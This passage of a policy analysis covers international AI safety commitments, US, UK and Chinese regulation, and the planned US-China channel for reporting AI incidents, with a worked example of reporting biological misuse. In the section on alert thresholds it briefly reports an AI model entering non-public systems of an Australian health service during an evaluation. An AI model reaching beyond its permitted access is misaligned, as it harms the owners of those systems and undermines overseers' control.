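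Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. MiniMax and others joined in February 2025, according to an updated British government list reported by MLex (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among the twenty signatories at that point.

Compliance was uneven. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025. An undated METR list from around the same time, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), France's Mistral and the American company Inflection. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that did not amount to frameworks for severe risks. None of these eight companies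 faced a penalty.

### Paris and New Delhi

The French hosts wanted a larger and more optimistic meeting. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, and the main topics were investment, jobs, energy and access to AI. The final statement had 60 signatories, including China (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They endorsed a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, and announced networks to study AI's effects on work. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement did not mention weapons or pathogens.

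A year later, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers. The declaration is a few pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures". The endorsers acknowledged that it "remains important" to understand AI's potential security aspects, but named none. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

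The three governments agreed in writing again, but on less than they had accepted in 2023. The Bletchley Declaration, signed that year, stated that frontier models might cause a catastrophe and listed biotechnology among the fields of concern.

### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

Washington declined to give its reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, so the best evidence of its thinking is the vice president's speech at the summit. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and that restrictions would protect established companies from new ones. He promised to keep American AI in the lead and free of "ideological bias", and objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He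 also said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator highlighted when it published *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

Fear of falling behind, though evident in that speech, does not explain the refusal very well, because the Paris statement did not require tests, delays, disclosures or anything else from American developers. China, the rival that Washington feared, signed it without slowing down. In the race model, signing would not have changed G or p.

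The wording of the Paris statement seems to have mattered more to Washington than the rivalry with China. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 fits this account, because the same administration signed the Indian text even though the rivalry had not eased. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* called the endorsement noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris. The Indian text still promised wider access to AI and better energy efficiency, but it respected national sovereignty and left out the UN dialogue that the Paris signatories had endorsed.

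Kratsios (2026), the American delegate in New Delhi, complained in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that that dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear" and said of his government, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, argued that focusing on speculative risks entrenches large companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He also worried that governments might use safety as a pretext for "tyrannical control". Much of this is an objection to who would make the rules, and would apply even if China had no AI industry.

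Competition could still have had an indirect effect. A government that expects voluntary principles to become binding rules may refuse them while they still impose no burden, and may then accept a text that is explicitly voluntary. Kratsios was also in New Delhi to sell American technology, with new programmes to help other countries buy it. However, the Biden administration had signed the stronger language of Bletchley and Seoul while restricting chip sales to China. Rivalry alone therefore does not make such signatures impossible, and the change of administration explains more than the rivalry does.

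Britain gave different reasons. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from the House of Lords, wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions around national security". On this account, Britain wanted a stronger document than the one France offered, while the United States wanted a weaker one or none.

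Many observers suspected that London was simply following Washington, but Downing Street denied it. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), describing the decision as one of national interest. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, which suggests it did not share the American dislike of environmental language.

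Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris declaration looks weaker after New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration was no clearer about global governance and hardly touched national security, but Britain and the United States both signed it. The two governments made the same decision both times, as one would expect if London preferred not to stand apart from Washington. This doesn't prove that motive, and good relations with India may have been reason enough to sign. There is little sign that Britain feared losing a race, since it has few frontier developers to protect and the Paris text would not have slowed them.

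In September 2025, Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council, while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). The two countries had reversed positions since 2023. China has given up very little by supporting UN oversight. Doing so may win it friends among countries that feel excluded from AI, and so far China has not had to show anyone a model. Its willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that it would accept inspection.

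### State laws and federal resistance in America

Domestic laws give more reason to fear falling behind, because they can delay a product. But the American laws on frontier AI, passed by three states, mostly require companies to publish and report information.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition includes incidents in which a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it, which makes promises like those made in Seoul enforceable by the state. If a company's own framework rules out releasing a model above some biological threshold,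 releasing it anyway could bring a fine of up to $1 million.

The law does not set that threshold, require a particular test or forbid a dangerous release. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but for biological weapons this duty mainly covers harm that has already occurred. An alarming test result or a blocked attempt at misuse would not normally count. Companies must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

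New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to developers of the same size. They will have to report incidents within 72 hours and could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the only provision that could have kept a finished model off the market. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the act closer to California's.

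Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Auditors can check whether a company does what it has told the public, which neither a published framework nor an incident report can establish. To assess biological risks, they will probably need to see sensitive test results, so sharing those results will create information hazards inside the United States as well.

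US federal policy has moved away from regulating AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order had required developers of the largest models to give the government their test results, including those from any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Some of his allies in Congress then tried to pass a provision barring states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, citing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI.

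Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the administration was working with legislators on a national framework that "protects children, prevents censorship, respects intellectual property" and safeguards workers. He did not mention catastrophic risk. CAISI's biological testing remains voluntary for companies.

Trump softened his tone somewhat in November 2026, telling Reuters "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

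His condition would permit more than its tone implies. If a law required a month of biological testing before each release, the average American lead of seven months would fall to about six and stay there, because developers could work on the next model during testing. The delays would add up only if testing also slowed research. A ban on training runs above a certain size could erase the lead within months if a rival ignored it. The state laws impose neither a month of testing nor a limit on training.

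The requirements seem unlikely to put the United States far behind, because writing a framework and reporting incidents costs an American company a tiny amount compared with what it spends on computing. Critics could fairly complain that the requirements treat companies unequally. A Chinese developer with less than $500 million in revenue escapes the main duties even if Americans download its model every day, and a state would struggle to enforce a fine in Beijing.

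### Britain's delayed bill and the Manchester Compact

Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In July 2025 Twycross said the government was still "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", but that any law had to fit "a broader global approach to AI security". The government had not introduced a bill by December 2026. It wanted international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

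A British AI law would apply mainly to American companies, and that may explain the delay more than any race does. Vance said in Paris that the United States "cannot and will not accept" tighter foreign rules for its technology companies. A legal right of access to unreleased models would end AISI's dependence on those companies' goodwill, but the government would first have to withstand opposition to creating one.

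Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued for urgency before a committee of senior MPs on 30 November 2026, warning that developers could be close to building systems that improve themselves with little or no human involvement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). In a letter to him published the same day at his request, AISI wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (reported in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

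Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

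The announcement does not name biological weapons, though the last guardrail could cover them. Burnham was mainly concerned with losing control of AI. For biosecurity, the guardrails on reporting and independent checks are more useful, since they would apply to a model that helps a terrorist as much as to one that escapes its developer's control. Their value depends on details that Britain has not settled. Developers might have to report only disasters, as California's law largely allows, or failed safeguards as well. The independent experts might come from the developer's own country or from abroad.

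AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, created a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, and announced £500 million for projects including frontier testing and cyber defence. So far, the government has only asked companies to cooperate. It is less hesitant about cyber security, where a bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but frontier developers have no comparable duty to report a biological incident.

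The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could block the compact or reduce it to another New Delhi declaration. American opposition to global governance makes such a declaration more likely than a text with compulsory inspections. That opposition may not rule out something narrower, since Washington has already agreed to a direct line with Beijing for AI incidents. The guardrail on reporting incidents might build on that.

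Waiting for the G20 also carries a risk for Britain. If London will not legislate until others agree, and Washington will not accept rules that might help China, nobody will act first. Britain is best placed to do so because a law requiring tests and incident reports would cost its AI industry little. The law would also give other governments a working example.

### British contacts with China

Most of what is publicly known about British diplomacy with China on AI comes from the summits. Rishi Sunak's government invited China to Bletchley in 2023 over the objections of some Conservative politicians, and Chinese officials joined the declaration. They took part again in Seoul, where the British government said it looked forward to "continued engagement with China on this work". Neither government has announced a bilateral agreement on testing models for biological risk.

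At both summits that Britain hosted or co-hosted, China joined the general discussion but not the testing arrangements. At Bletchley it missed the session on testing, and in Seoul it was not among the governments that planned to connect their safety institutes. One likely reason is concern about the security of Western models, and another may be China's reluctance to be tested.

*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham is now presenting Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement. Britain's testing expertise helps in that role, but Beijing has reason to doubt Britain's neutrality because the British institute assesses Chinese models jointly with CAISI. Britain could ease that doubt by inviting Chinese scientists to help design the standards before governments argue over whose models to test.

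### The commitments by state

The table lists the main commitments and proposals. China also has domestic rules that bind its developers regardless of which international agreements it signs.

| State | Commitment | Binding? | Cost to capability | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi declarations | No | None | None |
| United States | California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, on large developers | Small, mostly paperwork | Incident reports, whistleblowers and fines; audits in Illinois from 2028 |
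| United States | Seoul promises by American companies | No, but California can enforce a company's published framework | Possibly large, if a model crosses the company's own threshold | Published frameworks; further details go to Washington |
| United Kingdom | Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi declarations | No | None | None |
| United Kingdom | Promised AI bill | Not yet introduced | Probably small for British developers | Undecided |
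| United Kingdom | Manchester Compact | Proposal only | Depends on the standards | Independent experts, if the G20 agrees |
| China | Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi declarations | No | None | None |
| China | Seoul promises by Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI | No | Possibly large, if a model crosses the company's own threshold | None of the three had published a framework by early 2025 |

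## The 2026 agreements between Trump and Xi on AI incidents

The summit declarations committed the United States and China to very little. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and in September they agreed to regular talks on AI and a line for reporting incidents. Their governments had tried such talks once before, under President Biden.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them when they met in San Francisco the previous November. The agenda covered technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Han (2024) reported in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* that American officials planned to discuss how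 each country defined "risk" and "safety" and expected no joint statement.

The governments later agreed to arrange a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but it did not take place while Biden was in office. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) links the stall to whom the governments sent, and recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. Talks on biological risks would need such experts because a diplomat cannot tell whether a model's answer about a virus would work.

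Biden and Xi did agree on one thing, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to verify compliance. It was easy to accept because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and keeping the promise doesn't require them to share information. Warning the other government about biological misuse is harder, because it means disclosing facts about a company, a user and perhaps a pathogen.

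### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef plants but does not mention AI, and the only pathogen it mentions is avian influenza, in a line about American poultry exports. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, four days after the visit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, counted the planned talks among the summit's main achievements, so the fact sheet's omission of AI probably doesn't mean that Washington disputed the agreement.

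Trade negotiators took over from the diplomats who had run the Geneva talks. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, said this was because the trade teams already met often and had a stable channel. It expected the AI talks to lean towards trade matters such as export controls. This is a drawback for biosecurity because trade officials seldom know about pathogens, and a warning passed through a trade negotiation can become something to bargain with. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. They wanted a modest exchange of technical practice on shared risks, including weapons-related misuse, that required no negotiation.

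The US and Chinese delegations held their first AI session during the eighth round of trade consultations, on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) attributes this to China's commerce ministry, which did not describe what they discussed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats.

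American officials reportedly also favoured letting laboratories police themselves and share information. This makes some sense for biology, because a company sees a suspicious conversation before any government does. That same week, OpenAI called for secure channels where governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats. But a laboratory that warned a foreign competitor about a user would reveal how it monitors its users, and it could not make the competitor act.

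Competition was also affecting the companies' decisions. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in development but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sam Altman also slowed OpenAI's work. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," and played down the need for a slowdown.

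### What the two governments announced in September

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight. The table compares its wording on AI with that of the White House list.

| Point | American wording | Chinese wording |
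|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents |
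| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |
| Biology | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The official wording that sets up the SI Dialogue and the incident channel doesn't mention biology. The closest phrase comes from the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, who told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). That would cover a terrorist's use of a chatbot, but it would equally cover fraud or fake videos, and it doesn't commit either government to a particular step.

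Chinese scholars warn in a text from Tsinghua University in Beijing that AI could give small groups or individuals access to biological capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories. They argue that neither country would benefit from this, which is a reason to keep channels open while the two compete. So the subject is not taboo in Beijing, although the governments left it out of what they published.

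The difference between "SI" and "AI" is probably a matter of taste. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese list kept "AI". Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American usage, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The wording could still cause trouble if someone wanted to avoid using the channel. A small open-weight model that gives bad advice about viruses is certainly AI, as is a protein design tool, but few people would call either super intelligence.

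Reporters compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for it or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American and Chinese militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An unexplained outbreak near a military base, with signs that someone had used an AI model, might fall under either arrangement.

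The US government also limited the scope of the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who had rejected global governance in New Delhi, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the clearest account of what the SI Dialogue might do. He expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also wanted them to avoid misunderstandings, but warned that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

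For biosecurity, the exchange of testing practice is the most promising item, because CAISI's staff and Chinese testers could compare methods without either side handing over a model. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list testing among the topics. Bessent also spoke only of advanced models in general, so the two governments could spend a year of meetings on cyber tests and never get to biological ones.

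Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They held hands and hugged briefly but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xinhua, 2026).

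Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

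An administration that dislikes rules can still want a bilateral phone line, because the line leaves each government free to decide what its companies may do and can be dropped at any time. A global rule, by contrast, would bind American developers and give other countries a say. But the same dislike of rules makes it harder to add duties to the phone line, such as a duty to report, because those duties would be rules.

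The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a target for a single drone, which "major military actions" might not. China's published account contains only Xi's general remark about human control.

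Like the nuclear statement, the promise concerns how each government uses its own forces and does not require them to exchange information. It would not help if a private person misused a commercial model. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and described an American technological lead as the best defence against them. Chinese officials will remember those remarks if they are asked to admit that a Chinese model gave dangerous help.

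It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the SI Dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation there as the exchange. Officials may instead have met without publicity. Neither Bessent's remarks on 20 November nor the reported Chinese account of the summit defined an incident.

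Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The issues known to be unresolved are tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports and the future of the tariff truce. The United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on the channel is more likely to come from the leaders' private meeting than from the summit.

### A worked example

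Suppose an American developer discovers that a user in a third country has spent several weeks asking its model how to grow a dangerous virus. The model refused most of the questions, but the user also pasted in answers from a Chinese model and asked whether they were right, so the developer can see that the Chinese model was more helpful. This is plausible, since an operator in one of Anthropic's September cases also turned to a more permissive model.

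The developer closes the account and has to decide whom to tell. No general federal rule requires it to report the attempt, and California's reporting duty would not normally cover help that the model refused. American privacy law allows a company to give a user's messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens life. The company would probably call the FBI, and it might also call CAISI, whose specialists could help judge whether the Chinese model's answers would have worked. But it could also tell no one, and then the government would have nothing to send.

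If the company does call, someone in Washington must decide whether to use the incident channel. The Treasury led the talks that produced the channel, the Commerce Department houses CAISI, and the FBI would have the evidence. Intelligence agencies might want to identify the user before anyone in Beijing heard about the case. The governments have not disclosed who staffs either end of the line. If a warning arrives outside office hours, it matters a good deal whether the person answering is a duty officer with a biologist on call or an assistant in a trade office.

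Another difficulty is that Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models, which most naturally means the sender's own. In this example, the American model refused most of the requests, so Washington may have no serious incident of its own to report. The Chinese model gave the dangerous help, so, read literally, the arrangement would leave the warning to Beijing, which doesn't know about the incident, even though Washington has the evidence. The two sides could fix this by adding a sentence that covers incidents involving either country's models.

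The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for alerts. If it is low, the channel will fill with false alarms. Anthropic's 30-day check found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian. At that rate, if each one triggered an alert, a single company could produce about 400 a year. But if the governments wait for proof that somebody has grown a pathogen, the warning may come too late to stop an attack. A workable threshold might require a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, signs of intent to harm, and usable help from a model. American and Chinese specialists could disagree about each requirement.

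An incident outside biology shows how unsettled the threshold is. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American model's intrusion into a foreign government's system sounds serious, but this one did no known harm to China. Nobody outside the American and Chinese governments can tell whether Beijing should expect a call about such a case.

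Suppose that Washington decides to send the warning. The next problem is what to put in it.

| Detail | What Beijing could do with it | Why Washington might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version of the Chinese model | Ask the developer to check its safeguards | American agencies may be studying the same weakness |
| User's account names, payment details and times of use | Find the user on Chinese services and block access | It could expose an investigation, and the user may be innocent |
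| The pathogen | Judge how urgent the case is | It shows which threats worry American officials |
| The questions and the Chinese model's answers | Reproduce the failure and repair it | The answers may be usable instructions |
| How the American developer noticed the user | Improve detection in Chinese models | Others could learn to avoid the filters |

A first message could be fairly short. With the model's name, a few details to identify the user and a phrase such as "a virus that spreads between people", the Chinese developer could search its records and close the account. If the user had downloaded the model and run it on a private computer, the developer would have no records to search and no account to close, and the warning would be useful mainly for the next release.

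Chinese officials would still have to believe a warning from Washington. They might suspect a commercial motive, because American AI companies compete with Chinese ones and would benefit from a report that a Chinese model had helped a would-be terrorist. They might reasonably ask for the conversation itself, which is the part Washington would be least willing to send. The governments have published no duty to acknowledge a warning, investigate it or report back, and no promise to keep it confidential. Chinese officials therefore could not be sure that the case would not reach the press or be raised in the next round of tariff talks.

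The same doubts apply in the other direction. A Chinese developer that found a user getting dangerous help from an American model would have to report it through the Chinese government. Washington would then learn something about how closely Beijing follows users' conversations, which Beijing might prefer to keep secret.

If the user is in a third country, only that country's government can send police to the user's home, but it is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing. The two governments have not said who should inform a third country, or whether one of them may do so without asking the other. If the user were in Britain, American officials could send the British government the full file under existing arrangements for classified information. British officials would then know that a Chinese model had helped a suspect in their own country, but they have no announced incident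 channel for raising this with Beijing. They could ask Washington to pass on a question, or use an embassy.

### A habit of contact or an empty channel

Some analysts think the communication line is worth having even before there are rules for using it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Officials who have exchanged routine messages know whom to call, how long a reply usually takes and what an ordinary message looks like. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough at the September summit, but valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those.

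Others doubt that a channel can do much without agreed criteria. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared view of when an incident warrants notice or how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. A badly worded message could make this worse. If Washington reported that a Chinese model had helped someone work on a dangerous virus, an official in Beijing might wonder whether the Americans were preparing to blame China for an outbreak.

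The Cold War offers some support for both views. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not sign an agreement on nuclear accidents until 1971, when each agreed to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. But the hotline agreement at least specified the circuits and equipment, and both governments knew roughly what the line was for. American experience with China is less encouraging. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined.

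Regular contact probably helps most when the danger is a misunderstanding between governments, because a quick and credible denial may be all that is needed. The doubters have the better argument when a private person misuses biology, because the recipient needs particular facts quickly and the sender has good reasons to withhold them. Regular meetings might make officials more willing to share, but in a real case they would still need to know what they were allowed to send.

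The two governments could agree on the missing rules without a treaty. Each could name a duty office, agree to acknowledge any warning within a few hours, and promise not to publish it or use it in trade talks. They could add a one-page form for biological cases that leaves out the dangerous details. None of this would slow developers or require anyone to inspect a model, so competition over AI gives neither government much reason to refuse. They could then rehearse with an invented user and a harmless virus to test whether the duty offices respond.

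## China's rules on biological misuse and its open-weight models

If Washington warned Beijing that a Chinese model had helped someone work on a dangerous virus, Chinese officials could order the developer to change or shut down its online service. They would have much less power over the model itself. None of China's main AI rules explicitly requires developers to test a model for biological risks before release, and once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the copies others have downloaded.

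### What Chinese law requires

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, bans anyone from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. Laboratories must register medium- and high-risk biotechnology research or get approval for it, and private individuals may not buy equipment or biological agents on a control list. Health, agriculture and science officials enforce these rules. Someone who made a biological weapon with a chatbot's help would break the law, but the law does not mention AI or require the chatbot's developer to test whether it can give such help.

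China regulates chatbots through its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. If a service is open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, companies must tell officials how their apps work, and regulators most closely watch the ones they think influence opinion most. Under a national standard, which is formally voluntary but helps providers pass the assessment, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. These questions cover topics such as subversion, the promotion of terrorism, and discrimination, and a model could pass without being asked about growing a virus.

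The 2023 measures cover services for the Chinese public, so they largely exclude companies that only upload weights for foreigners to download. Beijing began to close this gap in October 2026. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue, including 23 in AI and five in biomedicine. The proposed controls would not apply to foreigners using a Chinese model through a website or app. Since 16 October, companies have had to register some transfers in advance. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

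Beijing could stop a dangerous release at registration, but it is unclear whether officials ask about biology at that stage. The reported safety provisions concern cyber tools. The draft rules would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

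The AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance from China's main AI standards committee, addresses biological weapons. The first version stated that developers must not train models on sensitive data about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons (DLA Piper, *China releases AI safety governance framework*, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second version, released in September 2025, as a significant advance that covers weapons misuse and the worldwide spread of open-source models, and includes a method for grading risks. The second version warns that AI's knowledge of such weapons could be "exploited by extremists or terrorists to acquire relevant know-how" (quoted in China Daily).

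The Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not sign, describes almost the same danger. A British official who wanted to discuss AI-assisted bioterrorism in Beijing could therefore quote the Chinese framework instead. But developers face no penalty for ignoring the framework.

| Rule | Binding? | Who enforces it | What a developer must do before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law, 2021 | Yes | Health, agriculture and science authorities | Nothing specific to AI models |
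| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Yes, for public services in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration | Assess security and register, if the service could influence opinion |
| Export registration, October 2026 | Yes, for some transfers; the wider catalogue is a draft | Ministry of Commerce | Register the transfer |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Nobody | Nothing; it recommends grading and reducing risks |

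### DeepSeek's release policy and Chinese testing

DeepSeek has gone further than the law requires. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks, which ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes. The company will approve online services and open-weight releases separately. It will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones in four fields, including chemical and biological risk.

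A model that is weaker than the best open model in a given field is L1, and DeepSeek can publish its weights under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the best open model is L2, and needs extra safeguards, an analysis of how close it comes to the company's "red lines" and approval from an ethics committee. A model that matches the leading closed models is L3. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will publish L3 weights only with documented evidence that the model stays far enough below the red lines.

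A model's tier can fall as competing models improve. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on some scale of biological skill and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model scoring 82 would be L3. If closed models reached 90 six months later, the same model would be L2, and if a rival had meanwhile published weights scoring 85, DeepSeek's would be L1, though it would be just as useful to a terrorist as before. This has some logic, since one more model adds little danger when anyone can already download a better one, but it means DeepSeek's restraint depends partly on its least cautious rival. The red lines should provide a fixed limit for L2 and L3 models, though DeepSeek applies them using expert judgement rather than numbers and has not promised to publish the full analysis.

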